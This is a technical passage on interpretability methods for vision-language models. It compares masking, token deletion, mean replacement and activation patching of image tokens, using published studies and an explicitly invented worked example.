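Their main experiment combined masking with a form of patching. Each synthetic scene had objects in four quadrants. The first question asked which quadrant contained, say, the only red triangle, and the researchers supplied the correct answer. The second asked how many blue objects that quadrant contained, and the model reasoned before it answered. The correct answer was always 0, 1 or 2, depending on the colours of the other two objects in the quadrant.

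Osaka and colleagues intervened at one of two points in each response, just before the model wrote the colour of either object or after the text had given enough information to work out the count, usually by naming both colours.

At each point, they either blocked all later tokens from attending to the image or performed an image-KV swap. The swap replaced the image tokens' cached keys and values in every layer with those from a donor image, which showed the same scene with some objects recoloured so that the correct count changed. They did not change the text's cached states.

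Blocking the image before the model had written down the colours lowered accuracy by 16.7 points, but blocking it afterwards did not lower accuracy. Similarly, the swap made the model give the donor's count more often only if it came before the colours were written down. Once the colours are in the model's own text, it can count them from there.

The two interventions give consistent results here, but the sizes of their effects can't be compared, because one is a loss of accuracy and the other is a rise in how often the model gives a particular answer. The later point also differs from the earlier one in more than the colours, because the model has generated more text by then and its answer may already be fixed.

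#### Why a donor's answer is better evidence than an error

Accuracy could fall after masking because the model needed the image or because the mask disrupted its attention. The swap helps to separate these explanations because researchers can predict *which* wrong answer it should produce.

For an original quadrant with one blue object, Osaka and colleagues made one donor with no blue objects and another with two. Before the colours appeared, both kinds of donor made their own count more common in the answers. The answers must therefore have depended on the content of the new states, because a swap that merely disrupted the computation would have no reason to produce more zeros with the first donor and more twos with the second.

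Using two donors also guards against a likely false positive. When the researchers blocked the image from the question and from the early part of the answer, every response in one set of images was "0". A disrupted model that defaults to zero would seem to follow any donor with a count of zero. But the donor with the larger alternative count always has a count of 1 or 2, so defaulting to zero can't explain why its answer became more common.

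Osaka and colleagues ran two further checks.

- In the self-swap, they replaced the image states with states computed again from the same image. All 59 responses matched the unswapped versions token for token. This shows that the code put the states in the right places, but it can't show whether mixing states from two different images causes damage.
- In the unrelated swap, the donor had one object recoloured in a different quadrant, which left the correct count unchanged. Accuracy fell by 1.2 points, with a 95% interval from −2.3 to 4.6. Mixing states from two images therefore seems to do little harm by itself, at least when only one object changes colour.

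The swap should also disturb the distribution of attention less than masking does, because every image position still holds a token and the donor scene is nearly identical to the original. A donor that similar would be harder to make for an ordinary photograph, and so far this result covers only one model on synthetic scenes.

#### The same words with different losses

A further experiment tested whether the text already written is the full explanation. Osaka and colleagues replayed the first 64 tokens of a response in two conditions. The replayed tokens could attend to the image in both conditions, but the tokens of the second question could attend to it in only one. From token 65 onwards, the researchers either allowed or blocked access to the image.

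| Source of the 64 tokens | Question's access to the image in the replay | Accuracy, answer access open | Accuracy, answer access blocked | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run with question access | Open | 87% | 81% | 6 points |
| Run with question access | Blocked | 80% | 66% | 14 points |
| Run without question access | Open | 83% | 67% | 16 points |
| Run without question access | Blocked | 69% | 33% | 36 points |

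The words are identical within each pair of rows, so the visible text can't explain why the loss is more than twice as large when the question tokens had no access to the image. When they did have access, they probably picked up image information that the model could later use in place of the image itself. Salazar and colleagues found this indirect route sufficient for one-word answers.

The size of the effect is less certain. Blocking the question from the image also puts the model in a condition absent from its training, which could make it more fragile later. The final accuracy of 33% is about what the model would get by always giving the same count, so this floor may have limited the loss to 36 points. The text after token 64 could also differ, and many of the wrong answers in the last row claimed that the quadrant contained only the object from the first question.

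The text itself probably explains the losses of 6 and 16 points, which occurred when the question had access in both replays. By token 64, 42 out of 100 responses written with question access already contained enough information, while none of those written without it did.

### When replacing tokens has no effect but masking does

In *Chain of Spatial Thoughts*, Schofield, Elmahgiubi and colleagues (2026) compared replacement and masking on tokens that do not come from the vision encoder. They trained a version of Qwen3-VL-8B to use "space tokens", placeholders in its reasoning text whose states are trained to encode the three-dimensional layout of a scene and the boxes around its objects. They tested it on VSI-Bench, a set of over 5,000 questions about distances, sizes and positions in videos of rooms.

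Schofield and colleagues first applied the Token Replacement Test from *Ablate-to-Validate* (Zhang, Bigverdi and Krishna, 2026). The test overwrites tokens with other vectors while keeping the prompt, image and number of tokens the same. If the model's performance barely changes, the content of those tokens probably wasn't helping. They then masked the space tokens so that the model couldn't read them while generating an answer.

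| Intervention on the space tokens | VSI-Bench score |
|---|---|
| None | 68.9 |
| Input embeddings replaced with zeros | 68.8 |
| Replaced with random vectors | 68.6 |
| Replaced with random vectors from the same distribution | 68.7 |
| None, in the masking runs | 63.4 |
| Masked during the answer | 55.3 |

Replacing the tokens suggests that the model doesn't use them, while masking them suggests that they contribute 8.1 points. Schofield and colleagues attribute the difference to where each intervention acts. A space token enters the language model with the same embedding whichever image it refers to, so the embedding can't contain anything about a particular scene. The token's slot gathers that information inside the model, by attending to the video frames and the surrounding text. It can still do this after the embedding is replaced, just as a zeroed image token picks up context in its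 first layer.

The explanation is convincing for these tokens, so the replacement result provides almost no evidence about whether the model uses the states that form later. Replacing an ordinary image token does remove content, because its embedding contains image information from the start. The two cases become similar only in models such as Qwen3-VL that add further image features in later layers.

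Masking removes the information in the tokens, but it also removes slots that the model had learned to expect and sends their attention weight elsewhere. The masking result is therefore weaker evidence than Schofield and colleagues suggest when they say it shows the *information* to be causally necessary. Still, the losses vary by task in a way that fits the tokens' purpose. The score for estimating object sizes fell by 15.3 points, while the score for the order in which objects appear fell by only 1.6 and route planning rose by 1.1. A swap like the one Osaka and colleagues used, with space-token states from a room of a different size, would show whether the model's answers follow the tokens' content.

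The baselines also differ by 5.5 points on the same model and benchmark. FlashAttention-2 can't apply an arbitrary mask, so Schofield and colleagues switched to the `eager` implementation for the masking runs. They call the resulting drop small and note that it affects the masked and unmasked runs alike, which makes the 8.1-point comparison fair. But the two implementations should compute the same attention apart from rounding, so a gap this large is a reason to check for another difference between the runs. Running the replacement test with `eager` attention too would give all the results the same baseline.

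### Masking the image and the earlier text in a dialogue

The swap experiments suggest that a fact in the model's own text can take the place of the image. *Seen, Said, or Forgotten?* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested this across the turns of a dialogue with Qwen2.5-VL-7B. The study allows a direct comparison between masking the image and masking the model's earlier replies. It used only masking and kept every token's position, so it can't show whether patching would give a different result.

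Let $L$ be the average loss on the words of the correct next answer, which is higher when the model finds them less likely. The researchers measured it with everything available, without the image ($-V$), without the earlier replies ($-A$) and without either, and combined the four results:

$$I = L(-V,-A) - L(-V) - L(-A) + L(\text{full}).$$

If $I$ is positive, losing both sources hurts more than the two separate losses combined, so each source can partly replace the other. In dialogues about photographs, $I$ was 0.164, 0.049 and −0.115 on successive turns. The image and the replies could partly replace each other at first, but this did not strengthen as the dialogue went on. A caption remained visible throughout and may have supplied some of the same facts.

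A more controlled experiment used 80 images, with two facts about each. The researchers wrote a reply that stated one fact and left out the other, then asked the model about both. They scored how strongly the model preferred the correct answer to a wrong one, and corrected this score using made-up words. When the model had no access to the image, stating the fact in the earlier reply raised the score by 3.87. Stating it also reduced the later benefit of seeing the image by 2.22. The model's states for the reply contained no reliable trace of the omitted fact, even though the model could read the image while processing the reply.

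This result seems to conflict with the replay experiment by Osaka and colleagues, in which image access mattered even when the words stayed the same. Both studies used the same kind of intervention, so the difference more likely comes from the task. Osaka and colleagues let the model read the image while it processed the question it was about to answer, so collecting the relevant colours in the question tokens was useful for answering. Chen and colleagues looked for a fact in a reply about something else. The metric may also matter, since one study counted correct answers and the other measured a preference between two given answers.

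Averages over whole dialogues can hide this dependence on the image. Chen and colleagues masked the image for all later turns in 2,064 dialogues, and the mean loss rose by 0.32. But the loss fell in 25.3% of the dialogues, which means the model assigned the correct answers a higher probability without the image. In a second model, Idefics3-8B, the mean loss fell. A near-zero average change in loss can therefore come from combining dialogues that need the image with others in which the image raises the loss.

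## Matching the intervention to the causal question

Masking, replacement and patching can give different results for the same tokens because each compares the intact run with a different alternative. The question "Does the model need these tokens?" is ambiguous because the tokens could be missing, unreadable or filled with other content, and a model may work under one of these conditions and fail under another. The table lists five questions that specify the alternative.

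| Question | Intervention | Held fixed | Main confound |
|---|---|---|---|
| What if the image, or part of it, had never been supplied? | Re-indexed deletion | Wording of the prompt; embeddings of the surviving tokens | Content, positions and attention shares all change at once |
| What if no other token could read these tokens? | Full masking or kept-position deletion | Embeddings and positions of the surviving tokens | The surviving tokens absorb the freed attention weight |
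| What if this one route were cut? | Masking of chosen queries in chosen layers | Positions, image embeddings and all other routes | Another route may make up for the lost one |
| What if the slots held generic content? | Mean replacement | Number of slots; all positions | The model may treat the filler as part of the picture |
| What if the slots held different content? | Patching from a chosen image | Number of slots; all positions; the question | The result covers only what differs between the two images |

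Whether a side effect counts as a confound depends on what the researcher wants to know. Deleting the image tokens moves the user's question to directly after the system prompt, where it would also be in a prompt without an image. If the aim is to find out what the model would do without an image, this shift in position is part of the effect being measured. It is a confound only if the researcher uses the loss in performance to measure the effect of the missing content.

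Full masking and kept-position deletion share a row because they are equivalent.

Patching also requires choosing a second input to take states from. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, illustrate this with the prompt "The Colosseum is in". States from "The Louvre is in" show where the model handles the landmark, while states from an Italian version of the sentence show where it handles the language. Similarly, patching tokens from a photo of a blue cup into a photo of a red cup can show where the model gets the colour, but not where it gets the fact that there is a cup, because both photos contain one.

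The direction of the patch also determines what it tests. Putting states from the other image into the original run tests whether the original states were necessary for the answer, while putting the original states into the other run tests whether they are sufficient to restore it. Heimersheim and Nanda stress that neither result implies the other.

### One question, four runs

Suppose a researcher has 500 photographs, each showing a plate with a cup on either side, and the two cups are different colours. The question is always "What colour is the cup to the left of the plate?" A model like LLaVA-1.5 has to use the layout to find the correct cup and then name its colour. The researcher removes the tokens of the left cup and the ring of tokens around it, about 30 of the image's 576 tokens. The accuracies in this example are invented.

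| Run | Accuracy (invented) | Cup's content | Cup's slots | Positions of other tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | 88% | Present | Filled | Original |
| Mean replacement | 52% | Missing | Filled | Original |
| Full masking | 46% | Missing | Unreadable | Original |
| Re-indexed deletion | 37% | Missing | Gone | Shifted |

Each run differs from the one above it mainly in one respect, so the total loss splits into three steps:

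$$\underbrace{88 - 52}_{\text{content: } 36} \;+\; \underbrace{52 - 46}_{\text{filled slots: } 6} \;+\; \underbrace{46 - 37}_{\text{position: } 9} \;=\; 51.$$

The position step is the cleanest comparison. Full masking is equivalent to deleting tokens while the surviving tokens keep their original positions, so the last two runs differ only in how those surviving tokens are numbered.

The slot step compares two runs that both lack the cup's tokens. In one, the slots still draw attention and supply the content of an average patch, while in the other that attention goes to other tokens. The 6-point difference could come from the attention weight, the average content or both. It could also have been negative if the model had misclassified the filler as a grey cup.

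The content step can also change how much attention the cup's positions receive, because a generic vector has a different key from the cup's own tokens. Patching in the tokens of a differently coloured cup would change the attention less. The researcher could then count how often the model names the new colour, as Osaka and colleagues did with recoloured objects.

Someone who ran only one of the interventions would report a loss of 36, 42 or 51 points "from removing the cup", and the figure would be correct for the question that intervention tests.

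The sample size limits how finely the loss can be divided. If 15% of the answers change between right and wrong from one run to the next, the standard error of a difference over 500 photographs is about 1.7 percentage points. The 95% interval for the slot step would then be roughly 3 to 9 points, which is enough to show that the effect exists but not to estimate its size precisely.

### Why the effects need not add up

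The three steps add up to 51, the total difference, because each starts where the last one ended, and this would be true of any four numbers. The 9-point drop from shifted positions applies when the cup's tokens are already missing, so it may not hold for this model in general.

To measure the position effect with the cup still there, the researcher can keep every token and change only the position numbers. If accuracy then falls from 88% to 84%, the shift lowers accuracy by 4 points with the cup present, compared with 9 when it is masked. Masking alone lowers accuracy by 42 points, so the separate effects add up to 46. Masking and shifting together lower it by 51, and the extra 5 points appear only when both changes are made.

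A backup source of colour information could produce this pattern. The model might get the colour from the cup's own tokens even if the position numbering is slightly wrong. Without those tokens, it might depend on weak information in nearby tokens, which it can find only if the numbering is correct.

Heimersheim and Nanda describe the two extreme cases as logic gates. If either of two components is enough for the right answer (an OR gate), disrupting one does nothing and disrupting both removes the answer, so the joint effect is larger than the sum of the separate effects. If the model needs both components (an AND gate), disrupting either one removes the answer, so the separate effects add up to more than the joint effect. In real models, a backup component usually makes up for only part of the loss. Heimersheim and Nanda cite one study in which the backup restored about 70% of what the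 original component had contributed.

Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, measured such a gap in the language model GPT-2 XL. They restored the outputs of neighbouring feed-forward layers together and then one at a time. For windows of three, five and ten layers, the peak effect of restoring the layers together was 1.40, 1.75 and 1.59 times the peak of the summed single-layer effects, respectively.

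The metric can also create an interaction, because a small effect may change the model's answer when its top two answers are about equally likely, but not when one is much more likely. Zhang and Nanda recommend the logit difference, which equals the log-odds of the right answer against a chosen wrong one. It captures effects that don't change the answer, but those effects won't necessarily add up.

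### Checks for each design

Four more runs help to show whether the differences mean what they seem to mean. The accuracies are again invented.

| Check | Run | Designs that need it | Accuracy (invented) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random tokens | Mask the same number of tokens elsewhere in the image | All that act on only part of the image | 86% |
| Position shift without removal | Keep all the tokens but use the numbering from re-indexed deletion | Re-indexed deletion | 84% |
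| Self-swap | Overwrite the cup's tokens with their own values | Replacement and patching | 88% |
| Text only | Delete the whole image and re-index | All | 25% |

**Random tokens.** The 86% shows that masking about 30 tokens does little harm by itself, so most of the 42-point loss is specific to the cup. The researcher should repeat the control for each type of intervention, because replacing 30 tokens with mean vectors may do more damage than masking them.

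Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022), in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, show what can happen without this control. They ranked regions of an image by importance and blacked out the top ones to see how quickly an image classifier's prediction changed. For ResNet-50, a convolutional network, a random ranking changed the predictions about as quickly as the importance ranking did, so the test gave almost no evidence about whether the importance ranking was right.

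The random tokens should form a block of the same shape as the cup, because 30 scattered tokens are a poor match for a solid block. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), a textbook, notes that removing scattered pixels can change a classifier's output more than removing them in an orderly way, possibly because the pattern of holes itself adds information. In a vision-language model, scattered removal may instead do less damage, because neighbouring patches can fill in for the missing ones.

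**Position shift without removal.** With this numbering, each cup token has the same position number as the token after it. RoPE allows this, and the causal mask still follows sequence order. As with kept-position deletion, the researcher should pass an attention mask of all ones so that the code doesn't check for packed texts.

**Self-swap.** As in Osaka and colleagues' version, nothing should change. The equivalent for masking is the logit comparison with kept-position deletion.

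Given only the question, the model guesses correctly 25% of the time. Accuracy after masking was 46%, so the model still seems to get some information from the rest of the picture, such as traces of the cup in neighbouring tokens.

According to *Benchmark Designers Should “Train on the Test Set”* (2025), running a benchmark with vision disabled has become a common sanity check. On *MathSight* (2026), a set of university-level mathematics problems, Qwen3-VL did better without images than with them. If an ablation left accuracy unchanged on such problems, we would learn very little about how the model uses images.

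A caption is a useful additional baseline. *Seeing Is Not Reasoning* tested eight open models on nine question-answering benchmarks. In about a third of the model-benchmark pairs, the model did at least as well with a short caption as with the image. Answering the questions in those benchmarks may still require visual information, but no more than a short caption can convey.

### Dropping three quarters of an image at random

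In *Seeing without Looking*, Lan, Walter and colleagues (2026) asked whether benchmark scores reflect what a model sees. They removed a random 25%, 50% or 75% of the image tokens after the vision encoder and projector, passed the rest to the language model, and measured accuracy on 300 POPE questions about whether an object is present.

With 75% of the image tokens removed, LLaVA-1.5 7B and Qwen3-VL-4B lost only about 3% compared with the intact run. Qwen3-VL-32B and Gemma-3-12B showed no steady decline, and both did slightly better with 25% removed than with none removed. On 300 questions, 3% is about nine answers, so the small improvements are probably noise.

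Lan and colleagues compared this with changing the image's pixels. They blacked out the top half, blacked out the top half and the bottom-left quarter, or mixed the image with random noise, which they call "blur". The table gives accuracy on POPE.

| Model | Intact | Half black | Three quarters black | 50% noise | 75% noise | All black |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 7B | 94% | 87% | 76% | 90% | 72% | 50% |
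| Qwen3-VL-4B | 95% | 87% | 77% | 90% | 65% | 50% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 96% | 87% | 81% | 89% | 60% | 50% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 94% | 89% | 80% | 78% | 54% | 57% |

#### How the surviving tokens were numbered

The paper and its supplement never mention position numbers. The supplement says that Lan and colleagues fed the shortened list of embeddings directly to the language model through `inputs_embeds`, an input option in the Transformers library, "or an equivalent mechanism".

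The LLaVA-1.5 result is very likely a re-indexed deletion, given the library's defaults. When a Llama-type model receives no position numbers, it creates consecutive ones, according to the description of a code change in SemanticDiff's *Remove unnecessary `view`s of `position_ids`*. A script could have supplied the original numbers, but the researchers would probably have reported that extra step.

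The Qwen3-VL runs may have changed even more. In a copy of Hugging Face's *modeling qwen3 vl* code, the language model by default numbers tokens consecutively and uses the same number on all three position axes, so image patches would lose their row and column coordinates. The code also adds the later image features only if the caller supplies them. If the script supplied neither the coordinates nor these features, the model would differ from the ordinary one even before any tokens were removed. The comparison would be fair only if the 0% run used the same script.

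#### Which question the result answers

The token experiment belongs in the first row of the table of questions. It shows that LLaVA-1.5 can answer most POPE questions from a random quarter of its image tokens, even with the wrong position numbers. The uncertainty about positions barely weakens that conclusion, since POPE hardly depends on token order.

Randomly dropping image tokens mainly tests how redundant the tokens are. It doesn't show that the model can answer without seeing the object. Suppose an object covers 12 tokens, roughly the average for the small objects that Neo and colleagues studied. If each token has a 75% chance of removal, the chance of losing all 12 is $0.75^{12}$, or about 3%. In the other 97% of cases, at least one of the object's tokens survives, and it may also hold information about the patches around it.

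Blacking out three quarters of the pixels lowered LLaVA-1.5's score by 18 points, about six times as much as dropping three quarters of the tokens. Lan and colleagues call the results of the two kinds of experiment "qualitatively similar", but two differences could explain the gap. Black rectangles can hide an object completely, and they remove its content before the encoder has spread it to other patches. Blacking out a random 75% of the patches, or deleting the tokens for the area the rectangles covered, would show which difference matters.

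The "no image" condition uses an all-black picture because some of the models don't accept a prompt without an image. This tests how a model responds to different image content, so it isn't equivalent to a text-only baseline. In a version of the test that also allowed the answer "unknown", LLaVA-1.5, Qwen3-VL-8B and Qwen3-VL-32B answered "no" to every question about the black picture. Their accuracy was 50% because about half the correct answers are "no". But "no" is also accurate for a black picture, so these responses can't show what the models would guess from the question alone.

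Another experiment by Lan and colleagues gives better evidence that the models can ignore a change in the image. They used an image editor to replace the object in the question with a different one in 117 pictures. The right answer was then always "no", but LLaVA-1.5 still answered "yes" 63% of the time and Qwen3-VL-4B 27%. This is a change of content like the one in the last row of the table, but made in the pixels instead of the model's internal states. The models seem to rely partly on the surrounding scene, which a token-dropping experiment couldn't have shown.

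Lan and colleagues therefore go further than their data when they title the token experiment "Vision is not Needed". They also conclude from the black pictures that the models do depend on visual input.

### Are the inputs too unfamiliar?

Masking, deletion and replacement all produce inputs that were rare or absent in the model's training data. Accuracy might fall because the model performs poorly on unusual inputs, regardless of what information was removed. If so, ablations would measure the model's fragility to such inputs more than its use of the image.

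Jain and colleagues demonstrated the problem in image classifiers. When they blacked out random patches covering half of each picture, ResNet-50's predictions shifted towards a few unrelated classes, such as maze, crossword puzzle and carton. The predictions also changed quickly when they removed the least important patches first, so the network seemed to be classifying the pattern of black squares.

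They call this missingness bias, and they largely avoided it by switching to a vision transformer and dropping the tokens of the removed patches. The remaining tokens kept their original position encodings, so this was kept-position deletion. With half the image removed, the transformer's predictions were still spread over the classes much as before, and when an answer changed, the new class was usually related to the old one.

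This is a good argument for deleting tokens in a vision transformer, but a weaker one for deleting them in a vision-language model. In another test, a transformer given blacked-out pixels also showed far less bias than ResNet-50, so much of the improvement came from the architecture. Gaps in the position numbering may also disrupt a language model trained on unbroken sequences, and LLaVA-1.5's lower MME scores when the remaining tokens keep their original positions suggest that they sometimes do.

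One option is to retrain the model so that images with missing patches are no longer unfamiliar inputs. Jain and colleagues tested this by training models on images with half the patches removed. ResNet-50 then handled missing patches much better, while the transformer's behavior barely changed. But retraining takes a lot of compute and produces a different model, which may not use images in the same way as the original.

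Another option is to replace part of the image with a more natural filler. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* says there is no agreed best way to erase part of an image and suggests blurring it or painting it over with plausible content. But Jain and colleagues could still roughly recognise many pictures after blurring them completely, so a model might recognise them too.

#### Does patching avoid the problem?

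Zhang and Nanda recommend using ordinary inputs that have a different answer instead of unfamiliar inputs. Their evidence comes from GPT-2 small and sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to", where the next word should be "Mary". They corrupted the second "John" either by adding random noise to its embedding or by changing it to "Mary", which makes "John" the right answer.

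In the intact runs, the attention heads that copy the answer directed 58% of their attention to it on average. After the swap, they directed a similar share to the other name. After the noise, they directed 26% to one name and 21% to the other. Zhang and Nanda take this as a sign that noise disrupts the mechanism as well as removing information.

The split attention alone is weak evidence, because a working mechanism should also split its attention when it lacks information about which name came second. In their next, more convincing test, they restored the signals from earlier heads that normally guide the copying heads. On a scale where 1 means full recovery, the score returned to 1.04 after the swap but only to 0.49 after the noise, so something other than the missing signals was still wrong in the noisy run. They describe their evidence as tentative but extend the concern to all methods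 that give a model unfamiliar inputs, including ablations.

Heimersheim and Nanda agree that patching tends to keep a model closer to its normal states than ablation does. Patching can still move the model away from those states, because a patched run mixes states from two inputs. Osaka and colleagues added their unrelated swap for this reason.

Patching is also narrower because it tests only the effect of what differs between the two inputs. Heimersheim and Nanda give the example of comparing "Angela Merkel is the leader of" with "Joe Biden is the leader of". The comparison can find the components that distinguish the two people, but it will miss those that only detect that the answer is a country, because they do the same thing in both runs. A researcher who wants to test whether the presence of any cup in the image matters needs a donor photograph without one.

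#### When unfamiliarity is part of the question

The objection about unfamiliar inputs matters less to an engineer who wants to know how well a pruned model will work. The pruned model will receive the same inputs in use, so the measurement should include any confusion they cause. The objection is also weaker for the text-only run, since the language model was originally trained on text.

It applies most strongly when a researcher treats a drop in accuracy as a measure of how much information the tokens supplied. The random-token check helps here. In the invented example, masking 30 other tokens lowered accuracy by 2 points, so gaps of that size don't disrupt the model much. The check can't rule out an interaction, because a gap in the region the question is about may disrupt the model more than a gap elsewhere.

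The researcher could paint the cup out of the photograph, run the edited picture through the encoder, and patch the resulting tokens into the cup's positions in the original run. Those positions would then represent a plausible piece of table instead of an average of thousands of patches. The result would depend on what the editing software painted there, so it would be worth repeating the test with a second program.
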